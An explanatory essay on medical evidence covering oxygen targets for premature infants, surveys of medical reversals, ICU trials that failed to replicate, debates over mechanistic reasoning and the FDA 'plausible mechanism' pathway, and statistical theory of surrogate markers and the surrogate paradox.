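The first sign that restricting oxygen was killing infants came from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. According to Neonatology on the Web, Mary Ellen Avery and Ella Oppenheimer compared infants weighing 1 to 2.5 kilograms from two periods. Between 1944 and 1948, when nearly all premature infants received plenty of oxygen, 95 of 1,152 (8 per cent) died in their first week. Between 1954 and 1958, under restriction, 186 of 1,492 (12 per cent) died. Cases of hyaline membrane disease, a failure of immature lungs, rose from 17 to 56.

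The relative risk of death is 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But much else could have changed in ten years, including which mothers came to the hospital. Avery and Oppenheimer suggested that some infants might need more oxygen. Silverman reviewed his own hospital's records from 1950 to 1957 and found no clear change in mortality.

Restricting oxygen may also have damaged survivors' brains. In a British study of 1,081 premature children, Alison McDonald found that among those born before 31 weeks, longer oxygen treatment was associated with more eye disease but less spastic diplegia, a stiffness and weakness of the legs. Because doctors had chosen how long to treat each infant, she claimed only "some indication" of protection.

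Kenneth Cross, a London physiologist, looked at national death records in 1973. In England and Wales, deaths on the day of birth had been falling steadily for years, but in the 1950s the decline stalled. Deaths on the following six days kept falling smoothly. Cross extended the earlier trend and found over 700 more deaths a year than it predicted. Blindness from the disease had fallen by around 50 cases a year, so he estimated that each infant whose sight was saved "may have cost some 16 deaths". (Dividing 700 by 50 gives 14, but both numbers were approximate.)

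A year later, Bolton and Cross (1974), in *Further Observations on Cost of Preventing Retrolental Fibroplasia*, estimated that there had been more than 20,000 unnecessary deaths in England and Wales and 150,000 in the United States since 1950. They also predicted that if lack of oxygen was responsible, the decline in deaths should have stalled only among small infants, and they found this pattern in New York State.

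This supports their explanation but does not confirm the totals. A small error in the projected trend, repeated every year for two decades, adds up to thousands of deaths. Small infants were also the most vulnerable to other new hazards. Doctors in the 1950s gave them the antibiotics sulfisoxazole and chloramphenicol, which later proved dangerous. Oxygen restriction also cannot explain deaths in the United States in the early 1950s, when most hospitals there still gave oxygen freely.

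Later writers have dropped these reservations. *NeOProM*, the 2011 protocol for pooling modern oxygen trials, states that over 150,000 premature babies died of respiratory failure from lack of oxygen. Bolton and Cross had estimated the number of deaths above a projected trend, not the number from a particular cause.

Still, restricting oxygen could have done more harm than good even if Cross greatly overestimated its effect. If lack of oxygen caused only a tenth of the additional deaths, restriction caused about 1.6 deaths for each case of blindness it prevented.

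### Lower or higher saturation

From the 1980s, doctors could monitor infants continuously with a pulse oximeter, which shines light through a hand or foot to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Nurseries adopted it years before anyone ran a trial to find the best saturation target.

The first large trials tested high oxygen saturation targets in infants some weeks after birth. STOP-ROP tested an idea close to Szewczyk's, that extra oxygen might curb vessel growth once eye disease had begun. It randomised 649 infants to targets of 96–99 or 89–94 per cent. The higher target did not significantly slow the disease, and it caused more lung problems. In the BOOST trial, 358 infants had a target of 95–98 or 91–94 per cent. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that infants with the higher target received oxygen for longer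 and that slightly more of them died, though the difference in deaths could have been due to chance.

These results were evidence against very high saturation but did not show how low it could safely be. Many units were already using 85 to 95 per cent, so investigators in several countries planned five similar trials comparing the lower half of this range (85–89 per cent) with the upper half (91–95 per cent) in infants born before 28 weeks. SUPPORT took place in the United States, COT mainly in Canada, and the three BOOST II trials in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

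| Trial | Infants | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT, 2010 | 1,316 | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| BOOST II, 2013 (revised oximeters) | 1,187 | 23.1% | 15.9% |
| COT, 2013 | 1,201 | 16.6% | 15.3% |
| All five trials pooled, 2018 | 4,965 | 19.9% | 17.1% |

SUPPORT's main outcome combined severe eye disease with death, because an infant who dies early cannot develop the disease. This outcome did not differ significantly between the groups. In the lower-target group, however, severe eye disease was about half as common among survivors (8.6 against 17.9 per cent), and deaths were more common.

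During the BOOST II trials, investigators discovered that the oximeters gave misleading readings around the boundary between the targets. After they corrected the software, the two groups' oxygen levels differed more, and so did their death rates. The British and Australian trials then stopped recruiting early. The difference in mortality of seven percentage points is probably exaggerated, because it comes from part of the data in trials that stopped because of that difference.

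The pooled analysis is more reliable. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* gives a relative risk with the lower target of 1.17 (1.04 to 1.31) for death and 1.33 (1.10 to 1.61) for necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of the bowel dies. For every 1,000 infants, the lower target meant about 28 more deaths and 23 more cases of severe bowel disease, but 40 fewer infants needing treatment for their eyes. This treatment usually saves their sight, and the trials found no clear difference in blindness, so most parents would presumably choose the higher target.

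*Pulse oximeter saturation target limits for preterm infants*, a survey of European units, notes that several neonatologists still worry about high targets and the conflicting results of individual trials. *Safe and sound oxygen therapy for extremely preterm infants* argues that the best target depends on the unit. If the relative risk of 1.17 holds everywhere, the lower target causes one additional death per 20 infants in a unit where 30 per cent would otherwise die, but one per 120 in a unit where 5 per cent would. A unit with few deaths but a lot of severe eye disease might therefore reasonably choose a lower target.

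European guidelines recommend an oxygen saturation of 90 to 94 per cent. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* mentions a suggestion of 88 to 92 per cent, a compromise that none of the five trials tested. *Retinopathy of Prematurity (ROP)*, a review from May 2026, still describes finding the best oxygen level as "a persistent challenge".

### What the parents were told

In March 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the American agency that oversees research on people, found that SUPPORT had broken the rules on informed consent. In a letter quoted by the Hastings Center, the agency said the investigators had failed to describe "reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death". Outside the trial, a doctor could have adjusted the oxygen to suit the infant, using the whole range from 85 to 95 per cent, but the trial randomly assigned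 each infant to one end of that range.

The campaign group Public Citizen publicised the ruling, and *The New York Times* called the failures "startling and deplorable". The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, defended the consent forms, according to *SUPPORTing Premature Infants*. The trial's supporters argued that both targets fell within ordinary practice and that nobody had known which was riskier. A chapter titled *Ethical Issues in the Neonatal SUPPORT Trial* argues that infants were safer in the study than outside it.

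Infants in the trial died less often than similar infants outside it, but this does not show that the trial protected them. Because parents had to agree before the birth, the trial favoured mothers who reached hospital in good time and received better care, which is another case of healthy-user bias.

The supporters were right that the trial was justified. Doctors were already using both ends of the range on thousands of infants without learning which was safer. According to the same chapter, Public Citizen thought review boards should never have approved the study, but blocking it would have left infants exposed to the more dangerous target for longer. The OHRP, however, was right about the consent forms. According to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), the investigators designed the trial to test whether a lower target reduced severe eye disease or death. They plainly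 knew that oxygen might affect survival, as anyone familiar with the history of oxygen treatment in the 1950s would have.

*The SUPPORT Controversy Continues* (Howard, 2015) reports that some families sued, but the courts found no proof that the trial had injured their children. Day describes an earlier plaintiff who had been randomly assigned to routine oxygen in the Cooperative Study and went blind. He won $2.88 million in 1980, although his treatment was standard care when he received it and he would probably have received it without the study.

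### Judging by one outcome

Doctors first judged oxygen treatment by infants' colour and breathing, without examining their eyes. After the epidemic they focused on the eyes and largely stopped checking whether infants were dying. The Cooperative Study was far better evidence than the Detroit breathing experiment, but only for the outcomes it measured. It measured blindness well and missed most of the deaths, which occurred outside the study.

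Randomised trials have shown that lower oxygen saturation targets raised mortality in extremely premature infants. The oxygen restrictions of the 1950s probably raised it too, but that evidence is observational and the number of deaths is disputed. Liberal oxygen blinded thousands of children, and no trial showed that giving it routinely saved lives, though the trials were too small to rule that out. Infants with failing lungs needed high concentrations to survive, so the harm depended on the patient.

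## Surveys of the trial literature: how often accepted treatments fail

Oxygen for premature infants, heart-rhythm drugs and hormone therapy are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often accepted treatments fail. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues report in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* that critics of evidence-based medicine point to successes such as penicillin and argue that the disasters are exceptional. Measuring the failure rate requires counting the treatments that passed their tests as well as those that failed.

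### Re-testing what doctors already do

Vinay Prasad, then at the US National Cancer Institute, and his colleagues reviewed every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), they report that 363 of the 2,044 articles tested a practice already in use. Of those, 146 found the practice no better than a lesser treatment, 138 found it better, and 79 were inconclusive.

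Herrera-Perez and colleagues, including Prasad, extended the search to three leading journals and counted only randomised trials. They found 396 reversals, which is 24 per cent of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. Their own figure, 13 per cent of all 3,017 trials, understates how often accepted treatments fail because it includes 1,373 trials of new treatments, which could not be reversed.

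The same correction applies to *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021), which searched three cancer journals. It found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials, or 4 per cent, and concluded that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them. But only 495 of the trials tested established practices, and reversals made up 13 per cent of those.

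| Survey | Journals | Tests of established practices | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | One general journal, 2001–10 | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–17 (one of them from 2011) | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| Haslam and colleagues | Three cancer journals, 2009–18 | 495 | 64 (13%) |

It is not clear why the shares differ so much. The two later surveys dropped a reversal if a systematic review contradicted it, but this removed only 19 of 415 candidates in one survey and 4 of 68 in the other. The journals may have published different kinds of trial.

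The cancer practices had been in use for a median of at least nine years before the trial that reversed them, and one had been in use for 50.

### What counts as a reversal

Herrera-Perez and colleagues called a practice established if guidelines recommended it or if there was evidence that doctors used it outside research, even occasionally. A reviewer asked whether this was too permissive. They replied that it was "a fair point", and that measuring how widely doctors used each practice would have required a separate database search.

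They were also quick to call a practice a failure, usually counting a trial as negative if it did not show that the practice was better than the older or lesser alternative. One of their 20 worked examples is a trial of yearly breast screening from about age 40, which enrolled 160,921 women. Its best estimate was that screening reduced breast cancer deaths by 17 per cent, though it did not establish a benefit (relative risk 0.83, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.04). Another example, a trial of the sleeping pill zopiclone, compared 16 people on the drug with 12 on placebo, far too few to show that it does not work.

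The list also counts trials rather than practices, and two of the 20 examples concern the same operation, coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. For the rest, reviews were inconclusive or did not exist, so the number of practices firmly shown to fail is well below 396.

### How many of the reversals raised mortality?

Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not count the reversals that raised mortality, but their 20 examples give some idea of how common these were. Significantly more patients died with the tested practice in only one trial. In six others, patients did worse in some other way. For instance, stroke patients who wore tight stockings to prevent blood clots had just as many clots and more complications. Most of the remaining trials found only that the practice was no better.

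The one trial with more deaths tested bypass surgery on a beating heart. Surgeons normally stop the heart and clamp the aorta, the body's main artery. Some worried that clamping might cause strokes and began operating while the heart was beating, and observational studies in the 1990s seemed to support them. Among the trial's 2,203 patients, those who had the beating-heart operation were 1.28 times as likely to die within five years (1.03 to 1.58) as those who had the standard one. A larger trial found no difference in a combined count of deaths, strokes and other complications, but two pooled analyses of the trials found more late deaths after beating-heart surgery.

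The estimate of one in 20 is very uncertain. The researchers picked the examples to show a variety of practices, and even a random sample of this size would give a confidence interval from nearly zero to 25 per cent.

*Anesthesia interventions that alter perioperative mortality* covers a larger set of 369 studies, though not all of them tested established practices. Of these, 330 found no significant effect on deaths, 30 found fewer deaths, 8 found more, and one found both at different times. If none of the treatments had any effect, chance would still produce about nine studies with significantly more deaths, so the total does not show that any of the eight treatments is harmful.

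Study size is more informative. The studies that found more deaths had about 2,300 patients on average, compared with about 355 in those that found fewer. One or two huge trials could account for much of that gap. But small trials are also more likely to give a falsely encouraging result, because they reach statistical significance only when the apparent effect is very large.

*Trials in adult critical care that show increased mortality* (Russell and Williams, 2016) covers only trials that found harm, so it cannot show how often accepted treatments fail. It lists ten intensive care trials in which the treatment raised mortality, and doctors were already using seven of the ten treatments. The ten include growth hormone, starch solutions and salbutamol, an asthma drug that doctors gave by vein to patients with severe lung failure. Of the patients given salbutamol, 34 per cent died, compared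 with 23 per cent on placebo. Nearly all ten trials followed smaller ones that, according to Russell and Williams, had shown an improvement in a surrogate marker.

Other estimates of harm measure something different. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues sampled 1,567 treatments from the reviews of Cochrane, an international network that pools medical trials, and found statistically significant harm for 127, or 8 per cent. That count includes side effects of treatments that do more good than harm, and the reviews had measured harms for only 577 of the treatments. Harris and Buchbinder, in *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*, cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of medical care is ineffective and another 10 per cent harmful. Those percentages refer to the care patients receive, so one common but useless test could count for more than a hundred rare operations.

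None of these sources gives a reliable rate for treatments that raise mortality, but they suggest that such treatments are a small minority of reversals. They also suggest that established practices that fail a trial have usually wasted money and caused side effects without detectably changing the number of deaths.

### Survival gains that disappeared

In intensive care, single-hospital randomised trials that showed fewer deaths have rarely been confirmed, though such trials seem much better evidence than a theory or a marker. Kotani and colleagues found 19 single-centre trials in leading journals that reported significantly fewer deaths. Researchers later tested 16 of the treatments in larger trials at several hospitals. These trials confirmed the benefit of one treatment, adrenaline for cardiac arrest. Fourteen others made no significant difference to deaths, and tight glucose control increased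 them.

The single-centre trials had a median of 231 patients, and some of their results were hard to believe. One trial of an antibody treatment for septic shock had only 33 patients, and 7 per cent of those given the treatment died, compared with 47 per cent of those not given it.

Not all of the later trials were fair tests of the original claim. The drug terlipressin, given with another drug, had reduced deaths from internal bleeding compared with placebo. The two later trials compared terlipressin with other active treatments, so finding no difference does not mean that it doesn't work. Even so, one clear confirmation out of 16 is a very poor record.

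Guidelines were slow to change. A 2001 trial in 263 patients with sepsis tested a protocol that used fluids and drugs to reach set targets, such as a certain oxygen level in the veins. Mortality was 44 per cent with the protocol and 57 per cent without it, and international guidelines recommended the protocol in 2004. Three trials published in 2014 and 2015, with a total of 4,201 patients, found no benefit, and the next edition of the guidelines dropped the recommendation.

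Guidelines had cited 14 of the 19 single-centre trials. For six of these, they have since dropped the trial or advised against the treatment, after a median of nine years. They still suggest the treatments from five others, although the larger trials found no difference in deaths. That may be reasonable where a treatment has other benefits, but patients have no good reason to expect it to save their lives.

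### Why the rates mislead

Researchers tend to re-test the established practices they doubt. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 established practices do not work, and that researchers, who can guess fairly well which ones, re-test 60 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 that work. Then 60 of the 150 trials end in a reversal. That is 40 per cent, the same share as in Prasad's first survey, although only 10 per cent of all the practices do not work.

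Some treatments, such as insulin for children with type 1 diabetes or stitching for a severed artery, work so obviously that no one would randomise patients to go without them. The surveys therefore never include these treatments, which makes medicine look worse than it is. Leading journals also favour surprising results, and a trial that overturns common practice is more surprising than one that supports it.

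Other biases lead the surveys to undercount reversals. The reviewers of Herrera-Perez's paper thought that negative trials often go unpublished, as Hampton's lorcainide trial did for more than a decade. Companies have little reason to re-test a drug that already sells well. Industry alone paid for only 9 per cent of the 396 reversal trials, while public and other non-commercial funders alone paid for 64 per cent. A useless practice may survive because nobody has paid to test it. The surveys show that reversal is common among re-tested practices, but they cannot show what share of all medical practices would fail if tested.

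These surveys also do not show how often mechanistic reasoning fails, because doctors adopt practices for other reasons too. Niven and colleagues reviewed 109 publications about abandoning medical practices. Only 16 gave the original reason for adopting the practice, and ten of those cited observational research. A practice may also have had both mechanistic and observational support, as hormone therapy did.

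### New treatments against old ones

Trials of new treatments give a better idea of how well a good rationale predicts success, because researchers have to commit themselves before they know the result. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) examined 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. It used groups of consecutive trials, which avoids selecting memorable ones. Just over half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, according to PharmaTimes' *Limited comparative efficacy is good for trial ethics, find Cochrane researchers*.

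Ethical trials should produce roughly this result. Cochrane points out that if new treatments were reliably better, there would be no real uncertainty to justify randomising patients. But nearly all of these treatments must have had a plausible rationale and some encouraging early results, or no one would have paid for the trial, and even so each had only about an even chance of proving better than the old one.

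Success was much more common in Prasad's survey of one journal, where 756 of 981 articles on new practices (77 per cent) found the new practice better. Some of the gap may come from commercial trials and comparisons with weaker alternatives, but a leading journal also seems to publish an unusually high share of successful research.

Djulbegovic's figure has its own limits. The sample was less than 1 per cent of all randomised trials and included none that were commercially funded, as the review's co-author Di Tanna (2012) notes. A new treatment that does worse than an effective older one may also still be much better than no treatment.

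### Should evidence about mechanisms count?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what doctors should conclude from such a record. Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning as strong evidence only if good studies support every step in the reasoning and no important mechanism is missing. Few treatments meet that standard, so in practice he relies on comparative studies, especially randomised trials. He can also point to treatments that worked long before anyone could explain them, such as aspirin, which doctors used for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain.

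Brendan Clarke, Federica Russo, Jon Williamson and their colleagues think this gives mechanisms too small a role. In their view, establishing that a treatment works normally requires evidence that patients who receive it have better outcomes, and evidence of a mechanism that could produce those outcomes. They think reviewers should grade evidence of mechanisms, such as laboratory experiments, scans and tissue samples, for quality, as they do trials. This evidence helps reviewers judge whether a surprising trial result is due to chance or bias, and whether it applies to patients unlike those in the trial.

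A trial published in 2001 gives their view some support. Leonard Leibovici randomly assigned patients with bloodstream infections to receive prayers or not, years after they had left hospital. The patients in the prayer group had had significantly shorter stays. Hardly anyone concludes that prayer changes the past, because that would contradict everything known about causes, and chance is a far better explanation.

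Mechanistic reasoning led researchers to try insulin, but patients' recovery convinced doctors that it worked. Researchers knew that dogs without a pancreas became diabetic, so they reasoned that something from the pancreas must control blood sugar, and in 1922 they injected an extract into a dying boy. Their account was far from complete, since nobody knew how insulin acts on cells.

Oral rehydration for cholera is a better test, because the mechanism was well understood and mattered more. Cholera kills by draining the body of water and salt. In the early 1960s physiologists found that the gut absorbs salt and water much better when glucose is present. Cholera leaves this process intact, so a drink of sugar, salt and water should replace what the patient loses. In an early attempt in the Philippines the solution was too concentrated, and several patients died. Doctors in Dhaka and Calcutta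 then measured what patients lost and adjusted the recipe, and controlled studies in 1968 showed that the drink greatly reduced the need for intravenous fluid. In a refugee camp in 1971, where intravenous supplies were running out, deaths fell from about 30 per cent to under 4 per cent.

The history of oral rehydration supports Clarke and his colleagues on how to develop a treatment and whom to give it to. Knowing how the gut absorbs salt gave doctors good reason to expect the drink to help in other kinds of diarrhoea. The history also supports Howick on when to trust a treatment, since a recipe could be fatal even though the mechanism behind it was correct.

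The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Clarke and his colleagues ask for evidence of a mechanism in addition to evidence from patients, so suppressing extra heartbeats would not have been enough for them to approve encainide. Their position is most useful for warning of harm, since torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure was also evidence about a mechanism. Howick's position is safer when a doctor has to decide whether a treatment saves lives.

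### The "plausible mechanism" pathway

The dispute became practical in November 2025, when the FDA, the American drug regulator, announced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments made for individual patients. Prasad had spent much of his career criticising treatments that doctors adopted before good trials had tested them. By then he ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, and he described the pathway in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Martin Makary, then the agency's head.

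The model was the case of an infant known as KJ, who was born with a faulty gene for a liver enzyme and could not clear ammonia from his blood. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated him with a gene editor designed for his mutation, which could not be tested in a conventional trial because it suited only one child. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine.

Prasad and Makary set five conditions. Developers must identify the specific molecular fault behind the disease, and the treatment must act on that fault or close to it. Developers also need good records of how the disease progresses without treatment. They must confirm that the treatment hit its target, and patients must get better. A company that succeeds with several patients in a row, each given a tailored version, could seek approval to sell the treatment. It would have to keep collecting data on safety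 and on whether the benefit lasts.

These conditions are much stricter than the reasoning behind most of the treatments that raised mortality. Extra heartbeats were a sign of a damaged heart, whereas KJ's mutation caused his disease. The conditions also require that patients improve, so a mechanism alone is not enough. If untreated children reliably die or deteriorate, a few clear recoveries can be convincing, as they were with insulin.

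The pathway is weaker at detecting harm. Hitting the target proves little about safety, since encainide and flecainide hit their targets in every patient who took them in the main trial. If ten patients receive a treatment and none dies of it, the true risk of death could still be as high as one in four. A gene editor might cut DNA in the wrong place and cause cancer years later. Parents may reasonably accept such risks for a child who would otherwise die, but the risks are harder to justify in a milder disease or one with a variable course, where a patient might have improved anyway.

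Another objection is that the pathway might spread beyond rare diseases. Prasad and Makary gave priority to rare diseases that kill or severely disable children, but did not exclude common diseases that lack good treatments. The main argument for the pathway does not apply to common diseases, because they affect enough people for a randomised trial.

In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance focusing on gene editing and on drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Draft guidance does not bind the agency or change the law, which still requires substantial evidence that a drug works.

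## Statistical theory: when a better marker guarantees a better outcome

Regulators approve some drugs because they improve a marker, and since the 1980s statisticians have tried to work out what else must be true for a better marker to guarantee a better outcome. They have found sufficient conditions, but one of them concerns how patients on the new drug fare, so nobody can check it in a trial that measures only the marker.

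### Predicting an outcome and standing in for it

A marker can predict which patients will do well without predicting how a treatment will affect them. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes individual-level surrogates, where patients with better values do better, from trial-level surrogates, where treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. LDL cholesterol is both, but HDL cholesterol seems to be only an individual-level surrogate, since raising it with dalcetrapib did not prevent heart attacks.

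A guide for doctors, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, requires a marker to correlate strongly with the outcome. A treatment's effect on the marker must also "fully capture its net effect" on the outcome, including any harm from side effects.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice turned this idea into a criterion that researchers could test. Let T be the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for placebo), S the marker and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both. The criterion is:

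P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Prentice wanted researchers who found that a treatment affected the marker to be able to conclude that it also affected the outcome. He required that the marker predict the outcome and that, once a doctor knows a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient received adds no information about the outcome.

The FEAST trial of fluid boluses shows how a marker can fail. Among children who were still in shock after an hour, and so had the same marker value, those who had received a bolus were more likely to die.

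Manyara and colleagues call Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Researchers can test the equation only where they have measured the outcome, and a trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. The comparison also groups patients by a marker value measured after treatment began, so randomization no longer ensures that the treated and untreated patients are comparable.

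### Four ways to fail

In 1996 Thomas Fleming and David DeMets listed four reasons why a marker might mislead. The examples here come from earlier cases:

- The marker is not on the causal path of the disease. Extra heartbeats may have been partly a sign of a damaged heart.
- The disease has several paths, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the marker. Radical mastectomy kept the scar clean but could not reach cancer that had already spread.
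- The treatment affects the outcome by a path that misses the marker. Beta-blockers prevented deaths after heart attacks while hardly changing the number of extra beats.
- The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease process, as torcetrapib did.

A drug that changes a mere sign of disease, or blocks one of several disease pathways, may be useless or only partly effective. It will kill patients only if it also does harm, and the marker will not show harm that arises elsewhere in the body.

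### The surrogate paradox

The formal definition comes from *Criteria for surrogate end points*, a 2007 paper by Chen, Geng and Jia. It uses the average causal effect (ACE), which is the change that an intervention would produce, averaged over everyone. The surrogate paradox occurs when all three of these statements are true:

- ACE(T → S) > 0: the drug improves the marker.
- ACE(S → Y) > 0: improving the marker improves the outcome.
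- ACE(T → Y) < 0: the drug worsens the outcome.

The paper showed that this can happen even with a marker that meets Prentice's criterion, or either of two later ones.

The easiest cause to understand is that a drug can affect the outcome without acting through the marker, as encainide and flecainide did by slowing conduction in the heart. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that if a cancer drug's lethal toxicity rises in proportion to its benefit through the marker, patients whose marker improves most may live no longer.

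The paradox can also seem to arise when an unmeasured factor affects both the marker and the outcome. Suppose frail patients tend to have worse marker values and are also more likely to die. The marker will then predict death even if improving it does slight harm, and every drug that improves it will do that harm. Strictly, this case falls outside the 2007 definition, which refers to the marker's true causal effect. But researchers often know only how the marker and the outcome are correlated in patients' records, so to them it would look like the same paradox.

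The least intuitive cause is that different people make up the two averages. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce an example that Chen and his colleagues invented with heart-rhythm drugs in mind. In a population of 1,000, it works out as follows:

| | Type A (300 patients) | Type B (700 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
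| Good marker without the drug | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Good marker with the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Gain in survival from a good marker | 98 points | 1 point | 30 points |
| Survivors without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

In this example, the drug affects survival only through the marker, and a good marker helps both types of patient. The drug triples the number of patients with a good marker, and a good marker raises survival by 30 percentage points on average, yet 49 more patients die with the drug than without it. This happens because nearly all the improvement in the marker occurs in type B patients, who benefit little from it, while the drug worsens the marker in 57 type A patients, the group that gets almost all of the survival benefit from a good marker.

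Yin and colleagues show that if no hidden characteristic linked the marker to the outcome, the two averages could be multiplied. Here that would give 0.622 × 0.301, or 187 additional survivors per 1,000, although only 26 patients die without the drug.

Even when the drug improves the average outcome, some patients may be worse off. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, construct a case that satisfies Prentice's criterion. The drug never worsens anyone's marker, a better marker never harms anyone, and the drug raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. Yet 23.5 per cent of patients have a bad outcome with the drug and would have had a good one without it. A slightly larger group benefits, so a trial would show only the small net gain.

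### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Wang and Taylor showed in 2002 that a better marker guarantees a better outcome if three conditions all hold. Here, μ₁(s) is the average outcome of treated patients whose marker has the value s, and μ₀(s) is the average for untreated patients with that value.

- **More is never worse.** μ₀(s) does not fall as s rises. A marker with a best value somewhere in the middle, such as oxygen in premature infants, breaks this condition.
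- **No harm at a given marker value.** μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s) for every s. Treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker. Prentice's criterion is stricter, because it requires the two to do equally well.
- **The whole range shifts upwards.** P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s, where S₁ and S₀ are the marker with and without the drug. Whatever cut-off a doctor chooses, at least as many patients exceed it with the drug. A higher average is not enough, because a few patients might gain a lot while many lose a little.

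The proof takes two steps. If the untreated patients had the treated patients' marker values but kept the curve μ₀, their average outcome could not fall, because the values would shift upwards and higher values are never worse. Replacing μ₀ with μ₁ cannot lower the average either, because treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients at every marker value.

In the example with two types of patient, the drug breaks the condition about harm at a given marker value. Among patients with a bad marker, 97 per cent survive without the drug and only 10 per cent with it. Survival differs because the group with a bad marker is mostly type B without the drug and mostly type A with it, not because the drug is toxic. The condition can therefore fail even when a drug has no side effects.

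A new trial that measures only the marker can show whether the whole range of marker values has shifted, but it can't test the other two conditions because they involve outcomes. Earlier trials may show that higher values never went with worse outcomes in untreated patients, which is reasonable evidence if the new patients are similar. But μ₁ describes outcomes on the new drug, which nobody has yet recorded.

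Testing whether the conditions held in an old trial is therefore less useful than it seems. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, call the question "arguably, irrelevant", since researchers who measured the outcome already know whether the drug did harm. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a drug that fails to meet one may still be safe.

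For a marker and an outcome that are each either good or bad, Yin and colleagues calculate how large the marker's effect on the outcome must be to rule out the paradox, without assuming anything about μ₁. In the two-type example the threshold is 37 percentage points and the marker's effect is 30, so their test correctly does not rule out the paradox. The test needs marker and outcome data on untreated patients from an earlier study and a trustworthy estimate of the marker's causal effect. The basic version also assumes that the drug acts only through the marker, but they extend it to other cases.

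### How far can the conditions bend?

Recent work asks how different a new trial would have to be from earlier ones before a drug that improved the marker did harm. Hsiao and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that uses one earlier trial:

1. Estimate the curves μ₀ and μ₁ from the earlier trial.
2. Bend both curves at random, to produce a pair that might apply in the new trial.
3. Apply the bent curves to the marker values from the new trial, and calculate the drug's effect on the outcome.
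4. Repeat this several hundred times and count how often the effect is harmful.

They call the resulting share the "resilience probability", which is a confusing name because a high value means that the paradox is likely.

They tried the method on two HIV trials that each compared three drugs with two. The marker was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the outcome was the amount of virus in the blood. They used data from 830 patients in the earlier trial and 352 in the later one. The drugs' effect was harmful in 1.4 per cent of the simulations, so the paradox seemed unlikely.

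That figure depends on how far the researchers allowed the curves to bend. They had to choose this amount because they could not estimate from a single earlier trial how much such curves vary. By their formula, doubling the typical size of the bends would raise the probability from 1.4 to about 14 per cent. They also map which sizes and shapes of bend would keep the estimated risk low. The map is more useful than the single probability because a reader who expects larger differences between trials can look up the effect on the risk.

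With several earlier trials, researchers can estimate the size of the bends from the differences between the trials. Hsiao and Parast do this with the marker and outcome of every patient in both arms of each trial. In simulations with ten earlier trials of 200 patients each, their method performed well if it allowed flexible curves. In one setting, the true probability of harm was 7.8 per cent and the average estimate was 8.2 per cent. When they forced the curves to be straight lines, the estimate was 84 per cent.

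Their test on real data is less convincing. They used clinical trials in schizophrenia and treated 28 of the psychiatrists as separate studies. The marker was a short symptom scale and the outcome a longer one. The method put the probability of the paradox at 0.15 for a psychiatrist whose patients had shown it and at 0.02 for one whose patients had not. The standard errors were 0.35 and 0.31, so chance could easily explain the difference, though Hsiao and Parast take it as support for the method's practical value. Some of these psychiatrists had as few as six patients in each group, so the apparent paradox may also have been due to chance.

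The result of the next trial remains uncertain however many trials have been done. Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting a prediction interval as well as a confidence interval for the average result of past trials. The prediction interval is the range in which the result of a new, similar trial is likely to fall. The confidence interval narrows as trials accumulate, but the prediction interval stays wide if the trials differ a lot.

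Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address the problem that a trial never shows how the same patient would have fared both with and without the drug, so it cannot show whether the patients whose markers improved are the ones who benefited. They consider a wide range of ways to pair treated and untreated results, and choose the way of using the marker that does best in the worst case. If the data cannot rule out that the marker is misleading, the method gives it little or no weight. This is a sensible default, but it may discard a marker that works.

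None of these demonstrations involved predicting deaths. The outcomes were the amount of virus in the blood, a symptom scale that overlaps with the marker, and two-year change in kidney function, which Liu and colleagues predicted from the change at 18 months. Predicting these is much easier than predicting survival from cholesterol.

### Evidence about a new drug

The theory can replace general confidence in a marker with a specific question. For a new cholesterol drug, the question is whether patients taking it do at least as well as untreated patients with the same cholesterol. If the drug also raises blood pressure, that is a reason to doubt that they do, even if its effect on cholesterol is excellent.

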